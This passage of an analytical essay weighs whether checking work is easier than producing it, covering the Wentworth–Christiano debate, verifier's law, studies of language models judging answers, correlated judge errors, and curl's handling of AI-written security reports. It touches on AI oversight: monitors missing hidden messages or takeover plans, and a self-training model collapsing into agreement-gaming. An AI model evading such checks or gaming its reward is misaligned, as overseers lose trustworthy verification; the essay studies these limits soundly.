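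The same comment thread has a more general version. If a fast process depends on *N* secret coin flips, confirming that it produced a certain output may require trying up to 2^*N* combinations, or about a trillion for 40 flips. With a record of the flips, the checker can rerun the process once. Checking is hard in such examples because the producer has discarded the record, so a checker who can demand it doesn't have this problem. The record shows where the output came from, but it shows that the output is good only if the process is known to always produce good outputs, as with multiplying two primes.

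### The exchange with Christiano

Christiano replied that most people who think checking is easier get the idea from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into committing it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He considers these experiences relevant to whether people can delegate work to AI because they come from situations in which people want to delegate.

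Christiano compares the cost of checking with the cost of doing the work oneself, so his claim is compatible with checking costing more than AI production. In the earlier invented example, a check costs 10, producing an item by hand costs 100, and having an AI system produce one costs 0.1. Delegation can still cost more than doing the work by hand, as it did in that example when only one in twenty of the AI system's items was good.

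Christiano compared the order for a halting program to an order for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile. If the supplier delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments to check it, but can ask for a taller one instead. Similarly, someone who orders a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The customer can tell the supplier to try again without settling whether arithmetic is consistent.

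How well this works depends on how much of the good work is obviously good. Suppose 20% of an AI system's items are good, a tenth of those are obviously good, and each item costs 0.1 to produce and 1 to check quickly, instead of 10 to check fully. The customer accepts only the obviously good items, which are one in 50, so the expected cost of each accepted item is (0.1 + 1)/0.02 = 55, close to the 50.5 for full checks in the original example. If only a hundredth of the good items are obviously good, the cost rises to 550.

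Producers can also restrict themselves to work that is easy to check. One commenter gives the example of websites that don't let users post raw HTML, the code of web pages, because it is hard to be sure a stranger's HTML is harmless. These sites instead offer a simpler formatting language that makes it much harder to do damage.

Wentworth answered that sending back borderline cases works only if the checker can tell which cases are borderline. An adversary looks for work that the checker will confidently and wrongly accept, so the checking method has to work on every possible submission. Wentworth also argued that everyday experience is a biased sample, because people mostly outsource work that is easy to check. Buyers of such work can see what they are getting, which allows a market to develop. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects the reviewer to find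 every error. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure.

Christiano replied that under the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either. For delegation to work, a checker needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The inspection game supports this up to a point, since a one-in-ten chance of being caught is enough to deter someone whose penalty would be nine times the gain. But a chance of being caught doesn't help against a producer who has nothing to lose, or where a single successful fraud does irreparable damage.

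Christiano agreed that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a single flaw anywhere and the defender has to search all of the code. But he argued that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody has found it, so if AI systems can search for flaws and report them, people will mostly need to judge the reports. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, makes the same argument in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, saying that it is much easier to judge whether a bug reported by a model is real than to find the bugs in a large program. Christiano challenged Wentworth to produce software with a vulnerability that is really hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

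Wentworth replied that people would rarely recognise such a vulnerability if they met one. A person shown a true report they can't follow will probably dismiss it. So the absence of known examples is weak evidence that there are none.

How weak this evidence is depends on the chance that somebody would have noticed such vulnerabilities if they were common. Suppose someone starts out thinking they are equally likely to be common or nonexistent. If there was a 10% chance that someone would have recognised one by now if they were common, not having seen any lowers the probability that they are common only from 50% to 47%. If that chance was 90%, the probability falls to 9%.

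In a final comment, Christiano gave reasons to think the chance is high. Difficulty comes in degrees, so if some true reports were practically impossible to confirm, others should take ten or a hundred hours, and people would have come across those. Researchers can also try to construct examples. In software, someone whose report nobody understands can demonstrate the flaw by attacking the system. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write innocent-looking code that does something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly after someone pointed it out.

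That is decent evidence about the kind of flaws people write for contests, but weaker evidence about flaws designed by a system much more capable than the contestants, which is the case Wentworth worries about. Demonstrations also require a safe and quick test. A successful attack on a test server proves that a flaw exists, but nobody can quickly demonstrate that a bridge design will fail after thirty years.

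Wentworth also cited jury trials as evidence that ordinary people can't always tell which of two lawyers has found the flaw in the other's case. Another commenter pointed out that jurors might instead misunderstand the legal standard or choose to ignore it. Jury trials would help settle the question only if someone could separate these explanations. Experiments can separate them by giving a judge questions with known right answers, and researchers have run many such experiments with language models.

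### "Easier than producing" and "easy"

Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which traces most of the two researchers' disagreements about AI, including whether to hand alignment research to AI systems, to a single belief. Wentworth's best guess is that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth thinks this is almost certainly wrong, and gives household goods as evidence. According to Wentworth, someone who thoroughly researched a random keyboard, refrigerator or water bottle would usually find flaws that the buyer hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen can hold the user's neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without thinking, and when the neck hurts later, the cause isn't obvious. Because buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

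Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Wentworth's examples show only that checking isn't easy, while Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than producing. To contradict Christiano, Wentworth would have to show that making a better refrigerator from scratch is easier than noticing what is wrong with the existing one. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, added that people can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a pepper grinder grinds pepper without being able to make either. Xu also disputed the description of Christiano's view, saying that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify that someone is good at their job and avoids hiring badly for that reason.

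Both observations can be true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chair has a hidden flaw that, over the chair's lifetime, will be as bad for its owner as losing 10 hours. Finding the flaw before buying would take 40 hours of research, and building a better chair would take 400. Checking is ten times easier than producing, as Shah and Xu would expect. But no sensible buyer spends 40 hours to avoid losing 10, so the chairs stay bad, as Wentworth observes. Buying a chair is still far better than building one, so delegation works in the sense that the buyer gains from it, even though they don't get what they would have wanted.

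One commenter noted that with unlimited effort anyone could find ways to improve any product, and that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed good design decisions rather than hidden flaws. Both sides offered only impressions. Wentworth's claim about household goods could be tested, but Wentworth concedes that this would take substantial resources.

Wentworth's reply to Xu doesn't depend on how common hidden flaws are. An object has many properties, and if even one is both essential and hard to check, the ease of checking the others doesn't help. Because people can usually outsource whatever is easy to check, the hard-to-check parts of a project tend to be the ones that remain difficult. This is a good argument that checking can become the bottleneck even if it is usually easier than producing, but it doesn't establish how many projects have an essential property that is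 hard to check. For many purchases, a hidden flaw is a nuisance, and the buyer can replace the product.

Some of Wentworth's other examples involve a vague goal. A person shopping for a refrigerator wants the one that is best by their own long-term values, but can't write down a test for that. A mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best wouldn't help, because the shopper couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about their values were correct. Wentworth describes the refrigerator problem as outside NP. As one commenter replied, it isn't a formal problem, so complexity classes don't apply to it. Nobody can describe a computation that would identify the best refrigerator, however long it ran, whereas counting the selections that hit a target is a well-defined task that may take too much computation.

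But a vague goal doesn't make checking harder than producing, because someone who designed their own refrigerator would be just as unsure what their long-term values required. They might learn some of this while designing it, an advantage people lose when they delegate. One commenter describes this in software teams, where reviewing a colleague's finished feature takes much less time than writing it. But judging whether it was the right feature to build requires knowing the plan for the whole project, and judging the plan requires knowing where the company should be going. Shoppers also rarely need the best option, and if two refrigerators are hard to rank, choosing the worse one usually does little harm.

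### Finding, confirming and ruling out a flaw

The positions are easier to reconcile when applied to a single product. Suppose a company orders a login system, and the supplier secretly builds in a master key, a 128-bit string that opens every account.

If the company can only run the system and not read its code, finding the key means trying up to 2¹²⁸ strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A computer that had tried a billion per second since the Big Bang would have tried about a trillionth of them. But if someone sends the company the key, one login attempt confirms the flaw. This is an extreme example of Christiano's point, and also of Wentworth's, because building in the key took the supplier almost no effort.

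| Task | What the company has to establish | How it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Which input, if any, opens accounts it shouldn't | Search, possibly for longer than the universe has existed |
| Confirm a reported flaw | That this input does | One login attempt |
| Rule out flaws | That no input does | A proof about the code, measured against a precise specification |
| Judge the goal | That this is the login system it needs | No agreed test |

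Confirming a reported flaw means checking one input, while ruling out flaws means covering every possible input. The definitions of NP and co-NP differ in the same way, with "some" in one and "every" in the other. Flaws can therefore be easy to confirm even if their absence is hard to certify. One commenter proposed splitting the dispute roughly this way and expected both claims to be true.

AI systems that report flaws don't close the gap between finding flaws and knowing that none remain. Another commenter asked Christiano what good it does to ask an AI system for a problem, fix it, and ask again, since the process never gives anyone reason to believe that no problems are left. If a program has ten flaws and the reviewer finds each with 90% probability, the chance that it finds all ten is 35%. Adding a second reviewer with the same success rate and unrelated blind spots raises this to 90%,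 while adding one with the same blind spots leaves it at 35%. Repeated review can therefore give good assurance against ordinary mistakes, but not against a flaw that someone has designed to be invisible to the reviewers.

The same is true of tests. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. In *Testing v. informal reasoning*, Luu disputes a conclusion people draw from this, that reasoning informally about code matters more than testing it. Tests do provide evidence that ordinary mistakes are absent. If 3,000 randomly chosen uses of a program all succeed, a tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one use in a thousand. But the login system would pass 3,000 random attempts, or even 3,000 billion, because the master key is such a tiny share of the possible inputs.

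A formal proof can cover every input at once. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program does a given job, but a computer can check a written proof that it does, so a company can avoid this problem by requiring a proof. The company still has to make sure that the proof establishes what it wants. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on software testing, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program, and what happens in reality, with a substantial gap between each and the next. A proof that the program meets its specification closes only one of these gaps. Wentworth argues that writing the specification is often as much work as writing the program. If so, checking the program takes at least as much work as producing it, even though a computer can check the proof in seconds.

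Some questions are harder than ruling out a flaw. One commenter suggests that checking a plan for a hidden message resembles a problem in co-NP. Checking that a series of actions isn't the first half of a strategy for taking over the world, the commenter suggests, is more like analysing a game, in which each move has to be judged against every possible reply and the moves that could follow. Complexity theorists place many such games in a larger class, PSPACE, and most believe that its hardest problems have no short certificates for either a yes or a no answer.

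### What verifier's law predicts

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei writes that the relative difficulty of producing and checking varies from task to task. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

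Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The reason is that AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and an automatic check rewards the good ones. Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
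3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by how good they are, instead of only passing or failing them.

Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates and tests large numbers of candidate programs, has worked on problems that meet all five, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side length one. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

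As evidence, Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has since solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. This leaves few popular benchmarks that are hard to check to compare with the solved ones, so the record can't show how much slower progress is on other tasks. Wei proposes no unit of verifiability, so "proportional" isn't meant as a measurement.

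The fifth condition, a graded score, also matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Factoring a 2,000-digit product of two primes meets the first four conditions, but a wrong guess doesn't show how close it was, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Wei suggests getting a graded score by averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, which works only if some attempts succeed.

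Wei points out that people can make checking easier by preparing for it. An answer key makes any proposed answer to a maths problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests does the same for code. In the units of the earlier example, suppose writing the tests takes 200 and reduces each check from 10 to 0.1. The tests then reduce the total from the 21st candidate on. Preparation therefore addresses the gap for tasks that recur or take many attempts, but not for a contract that a client will sign once.

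The fourth condition becomes more demanding as problems get harder, because fewer attempts are correct. When few attempts are correct, even a small rate of false acceptance means that reinforcement learning mostly rewards bad work.

If Wei is right, training will also change which errors remain. Suppose work has to meet two requirements, one that is easy to check and one that takes too much effort to check, and a model meets each half the time, independently. The check rejects half of the work, and half of what passes is good. Training then raises the model's success on the checkable requirement to 99% but doesn't change its success on the other. The share of all work that is good rises from 25% to nearly 50%, but half of what passes is still bad, and the check now rejects only 1% of the work. It caught two thirds of the bad items before training and catches about 2% afterwards. The outcome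 would be better if learning to meet the checkable requirement also helped the model meet the other one, and worse if the model learned to pass the check in ways that made it fail the other requirement more often.

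## Experiments in which language models judge answers

Researchers use questions with known answers to measure whether a model judges answers better than it produces them. A model answers each question many times, and a judge, which can be the same model or a different one, accepts or rejects each answer without seeing the correct one. The researchers then compare the accuracy of the accepted answers with that of all the answers.

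The gain from filtering is the difference between the accuracy of the accepted answers and the accuracy of all the answers. It is positive whenever the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so a judge can help even if it is less accurate than the producer. Suppose the producer is right 90% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are correct only 86% of the time, but the accepted answers are right 94% of the time. A judge can also be more accurate than the producer and not help. If only 30% of the answers are right, a judge that rejects 90% of them at random gives the correct verdict 66% of the time, but the answers it accepts are still right only 30% of the time.

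### The first measurements

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the generation-verification gap as this gain, so it measures how much a verification advantage helps in practice. They tested seven families of open models, including Qwen-2 and Llama-3, mainly on maths problems. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. All were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and all are now outdated.

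The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, although a fair number of those answers were right. Among the larger models, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose with the amount of computation used to train them. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, a larger judge increased the gain, while a larger answering model reduced it.

Filtering produced almost no gain on some tasks. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and filtering changed that by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise a right answer to a trivia question as to give one.

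The Sudoku results were more surprising, because checking a finished four-by-four grid takes only a few comparisons. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these puzzles from 9% to 26%, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing, because they could not reliably carry out the check. Complexity theory describes how much work a check takes for a program that performs it correctly, so it can't predict whether a particular model will get the check right.

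Song and colleagues also trained models on the answers the models had accepted, hoping each round would produce a better model with better answers to accept. The gain fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds in both small and large models. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models had rejected correct answers that they rarely gave.

### Why a better producer can weaken the check

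*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how the model that produces an answer affects the model that judges it. It used 15 models as both producers and judges: 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions of college-level knowledge and 901 reasoning problems. Each model answered each question 64 times. The judges then saw eight of those answers, four right and four wrong where possible, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

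Judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems, meaning those that fewer of the 15 models could solve, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. Their written reasoning suggests that false rejections rose because judges often solved the problem themselves and compared results. A judge that got a hard problem wrong would then reject the correct answer for not matching its own. In 39% of the false rejections on hard problems, the judge's reasoning contained such a mistake.

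Judges accepted most correct answers whichever model had written them, but they caught a much smaller share of the errors when the producer was strong. On maths problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the producers on problems that every one of them had got wrong at least once, so problem difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference.

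This result matters most for the generation-verification gap. In the earlier examples, the check accepted wrong answers at a fixed rate, so a better producer always meant fewer errors after the check. The next table uses the two measured rates instead. For illustration, it assumes that the weaker producer is right half the time, the stronger one is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers from either.

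| Producer | Wrong answers per 100 | Wrong answers that pass | Accuracy before the check | Accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50 | 16 | 50% | 75% |
| Stronger | 20 | 17 | 80% | 82% |

The stronger producer makes 30 fewer errors per 100 answers, but the judge accepts about as many wrong answers from it as from the weaker one. Its accepted answers are still better overall, but almost all of that quality comes from the producer. The check costs the same for both producers, yet it adds 25 points for the weaker one and only 2 for the stronger. Anyone who measured the judge on the weaker model's work and then switched producers would greatly overestimate how much the judge's approval adds.

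Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the different mistakes that weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make other errors visible on the surface. A strong model might overlook one case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a tidy solution with a wrong answer. They confirmed the trend in surface errors by having another language model classify the solutions, so this part of the evidence depends on an AI judge.

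Ability alone probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%, because the judge and the stronger producer both come from Alibaba's Qwen series and may share weaknesses. But the general pattern held for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas, and Song and colleagues had also seen it.

Using a stronger judge had limited benefit. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at judging. On hard maths problems, however, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, averaged across right and wrong answers, where guessing gives 50%. When strong models produced the answers, using either GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the judge raised accuracy by at most about ten points. On hard reasoning problems, judges did worse than guessing, so filtering by their verdicts would have lowered accuracy.

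With a good check, a smaller, cheaper model whose errors are easy to spot can be nearly as useful as a larger, more expensive one. On one group of maths problems, Google's Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

All 15 models are outdated, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The trend is more likely to last, since it appeared across models of very different strength. The study can't show whether the catch rate rises or falls when judges and producers improve together.

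### Newer models as judges of mathematics

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as judges of their own work, so the judge and the producer were equally strong. Three frontier models of the time wrote solutions to difficult open-ended maths problems, and human annotators marked every step. The models then checked their own steps. Each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would have scored the same on both measures, so these models rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. This is a verification advantage on hard problems, although it concerns single steps and not whole solutions.

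*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judge whole proofs. The proofs were AI-written solutions to olympiad-level problems, and human experts had already graded them. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

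The smaller models scored at most about ten points lower, mostly because they accepted more flawed proofs. They were also less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. By this measure, a model can judge proofs without being strong enough to write them. But when correct proofs are rare, even an accurate judge can accept more wrong proofs than right ones. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's 87.7% accuracy were the same for right and wrong proofs, and only one proof in ten were right, 44% of the proofs it accepted would be right.

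The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading cut GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27%, largely by making it reject correct proofs. So a score for how well a model judges applies to the model and prompt together.

Naik and colleagues describe two ways in which judges accepted flawed proofs. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty step in its own reasoning and approved it. In other cases, the judge noticed a missing argument, supplied it, and passed the proof as if the author had included it. One of the prompts that worked against this has the model repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

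Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for more prompts of this kind. With twelve of them combined, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found 137 of 140 errors, compared with 108 with the strictest prompt alone. Failing a proof whenever any prompt turns up an error would reject too many good proofs, so the researchers chose a milder procedure that runs twelve checks and accepts a proof if it passes at least eight. Using this procedure instead of a single check raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set of proofs, so the small model already had most of the ability it needed.

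### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic kinds of verification advantage. They studied the factual kind by inventing facts that no model could already know, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. In every family, the models learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could give the right answer themselves. With more training, most of the models caught up on recall and the advantage shrank. After further training on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

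Next, they replaced the answer to each fact in the training material. The models switched to stating the new answer but still confirmed the old one when asked about it. Nothing in the new material indicated that the old answer was wrong. This is a serious weakness in a fact-checker, because real updates rarely mention what they replace. For example, a news report may name a new chief executive without mentioning that the previous one has left.

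GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed similar patterns on real data from 2002 to 2024. Davidson and colleagues compared share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which vary widely in how much people write about them. The models could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, and could do both for the best-known ones. For facts in between, they were better at recognising than recalling. When asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown a score, it accepted the correct one 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. More reasoning effort didn't close the gap. On weekly music charts, the models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later.

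These results seem to conflict with those of Song and colleagues, who found no advantage on trivia. The most likely explanation is that the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues made up the false scores themselves, whereas the models in Song and colleagues' study had to reject their own wrong answers. If GPT 5.4 could reject its own false scores as easily as the researchers' false scores, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. But a model gives a false score because it rates that score as likely, and it will probably do so again when asked to judge it.

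### Picking the right answer out of a hundred

A judge's mistakes do a different kind of harm when the producer has already found the right answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B answer each question 100 times, then tried to select a correct answer with a system called Weaver. Weaver combines 33 weak judges, each an open language model or reward model (a model that scores answers) with up to 72 billion parameters.

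Weaver combines the scores of several judges. Because the judges vary a lot in accuracy, a simple average gives too much weight to the bad ones. Weighting them by accuracy would normally require many questions with known answers, but Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree with one another, and needs the right answers for only about 1% of the questions.

In a simplified version, each judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges with accuracies *x* and *y* then agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2*x* − 1)(2*y* − 1). Three judges form three pairs, which give three equations that can be solved for the three accuracies without knowing which answers are right. If the pairs agree 74%, 58% and 56% of the time, the only solution in which every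 judge is right more than half the time is 90%, 80% and 60%.

Weaver also discards judges that appear uninformative and converts the remaining scores to accept-or-reject votes. These are the results across four benchmarks of maths, science and general knowledge:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Llama judging its own answers | 66.9% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% |
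| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% |

Choosing the most common answer left a selection shortfall of 19.7 points, which Weaver reduced to 4.2. With Weaver, Llama scored slightly higher than o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that scored 86.7% with a single answer. These models are now outdated, but the comparison shows how much choosing better among existing answers can improve results. Using Llama's own judgments to choose among its answers gave worse results than taking its first answer.

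Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so one of 100 attempts can be correct by luck. On the fourth, a set of maths problems, the shortfall fell from 15.6 points to 5.2, so the improvement doesn't depend on lucky guesses. But Weaver performed poorly on a harder set of maths problems, where few of the 100 answers were right.

With 33 judges and 100 answers, selecting an answer to a single question can require 3,300 verdicts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the judges' combined score, which cut the computation for checking by 99.97% and kept about 98% of the accuracy. As with an answer key, the preparation is worthwhile only if there are many similar questions.

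The method's weak point is its assumption that judges err independently. Suppose two judges are each 60% accurate but always give the same verdict, and a third is independent and 80% accurate. The first two agree with each other 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third 56% of the time. From these rates, the equations give an accuracy of 100% for each of the two weak judges and 56% for the good one.

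### Judges that make the same mistakes

How often models share errors therefore matters for any plan to have AI check AI. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements across 37 open models and nine benchmarks: a model judging its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families.

Filtering answers with a judge helped most when the judge and the producer came from different model families, and least when models judged their own answers. Judges accepted more of a producer's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more similar. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family, but not from models in other families. Training models to reason widened this difference.

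Song and colleagues had found that self-judging improved with scale, but they had tested older models without that training. Lu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because newer models often check themselves while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. A model that has already corrected the errors it can detect will find few more when it judges the same answer. On this account, a small gain from self-judging doesn't mean that the model is bad at checking, because the accuracy of its first answer already includes the benefit. Lu and colleagues' models are also outdated, but models that check their own reasoning are now the norm.

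Newer studies suggest that a judge from another company is only partly independent of the model it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that judges favor models similar to themselves and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, and finds more agreement among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since better models may prefer wrong options that are closer to being right.

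In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. If there were three wrong options and models picked among them at random, two failing models would agree a third of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote's selection shortfall was 14 points. Adding models that share the same misconception would not reduce that shortfall.

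The evidence on how often two models fail on the same question is less discouraging. On questions about share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each right more than 90% of the time, and Davidson and colleagues found that they failed together at more than twice the rate expected by chance. If each model failed on 8% of questions, double the chance rate would still mean that they shared only about a sixth of their errors, and a second model would help with most of the others.

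Shared errors also limit what repeated checks can do. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability *α* of fooling the judge. The chance that a wrong answer passes *k* checks is then the average of *α*<sup>*k*</sup> over all the producer's errors. Suppose 20% of the errors always fool the judge, and the other 80% fool it one time in ten. A single check lets 28% of errors through. Three checks still let through about 20%, and no number of checks can bring the rate below that, whereas three independent checks with the same single-check rate would let through only 2%. To measure the share of errors that always fool the judge, researchers have to test the judge on the producer's own errors, because errors that they plant or borrow from another model may be much easier to catch.

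A panel of different judges can lower this floor. But according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, the benefit shrinks as models become more alike. One cause is that models prefer text they find predictable, and they find their own text the most predictable. Even a different kind of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised models that score work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, even with more reasoning effort. However, "error" here means disagreement with human raters, who may have followed conventions that nobody told the judges about.

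Judges can also miss errors simply because they have not seen the task or the source material, as happened in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). In one example, a judge flagged a bad answer once it could read the three passages the answer was based on. This kind of failure is easy to fix, and it doesn't show whether the judge and the producer reason in similar ways.

Shared errors do the most damage when a model learns from the verdicts. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model answer each maths problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers. On the largest set of problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400–600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing near-random text followed by almost the same final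 answer to every problem, which earned a perfect score for agreement. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but choosing when to stop requires some problems with known answers. The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is now outdated, but the method would reward any model for agreement regardless of correctness.

### When the model has to write the check

In all of these experiments, the judge receives an answer and gives a verdict on it. In practice, checking often begins with writing the tests or the answer key. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, find that models are much worse at writing these than at judging single items.

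One of their tests used lists of numbers and simple rules, such as "is even" or "is prime". Qwen2.5-72B applied the rules without mistakes when it judged one number at a time, but it scored 0.79 when it had to list all the numbers that fit a rule. A score of 1 means the list has no missing or wrongly included numbers. In a similar test with words, models that had to write the rule as a short program scored about 0.99.

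The consequences were worse with code. Chen and colleagues had models write tests for 164 programming problems and ran the tests on solutions already known to be right or wrong. The tests from Qwen2.5-72B rejected 97% of the wrong solutions but also 58% of the right ones, and most other models' tests were even stricter. When a test was faulty, the model had usually chosen a sensible input but worked out the wrong expected result. Trying again doesn't help the producer then, because a correct program will fail that test every time.

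Items missing from an answer key are also hard for a reviewer to notice, because there is no entry to check. When Chen and colleagues planted wrong entries and omissions, models detected the wrong entries six to seven times as often as the omissions.

The models judged better than they wrote, so this isn't evidence against a verification advantage. It does weaken the idea that preparation makes checking easy, at least when the same AI does the preparing. Most of the experiments used older open models that answered without reasoning first. Reasoning removed the difference for GPT-5.1 when it had a simple rule to apply, but it didn't improve the tests GPT-5.1 wrote for code, and it only partly helped a model from Anthropic's Opus series.

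A simple safeguard is to run each set of tests on one solution known to be correct and discard the set if it rejects that solution. This cut false rejections to 5% or less, but it discarded between 61% and 95% of the test sets. Chen and colleagues saved many of them by running the correct solution and copying its results into the tests. For one model, this raised the share of usable test sets from 21% to 69%, and the usable sets still caught about 95% of wrong programs. Both methods need a correct solution, which for a new task is often what the user wants the AI system to produce.

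## Security reports to curl and other software projects

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, people who maintain software don't know in advance whether a stranger's report of a security flaw is correct, and AI has made such reports very easy to write. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles contain it. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it, estimates that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations.

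The curl project asks anyone who finds a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use, to report it. From April 2019 to January 2026, it ran a bug bounty, which paid people for correct reports. By July 2025, the bounty had paid more than $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities.

### What a maintainer does with a report

In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg lists the steps in handling a security report. A maintainer verifies the claim, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, and writes an advisory explaining the problem to users. The maintainer also discusses all this with the reporter and the rest of the security team. A confirmed vulnerability gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams around the world use.

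A false report goes through only the first step or two, while a true one goes through all of them. So work can pile up in three places: rejecting false reports, judging how serious a flaw is, and repairing it. At curl, false reports were the main problem until early 2026. Since then, the main problems have been judging how serious flaws are and repairing them.

Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that three or four of the team's seven members each spend 30 minutes to three hours checking a report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of the others may have only three hours a week for it, and a single bad report can use up all of that.

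### False reports, 2025 to January 2026

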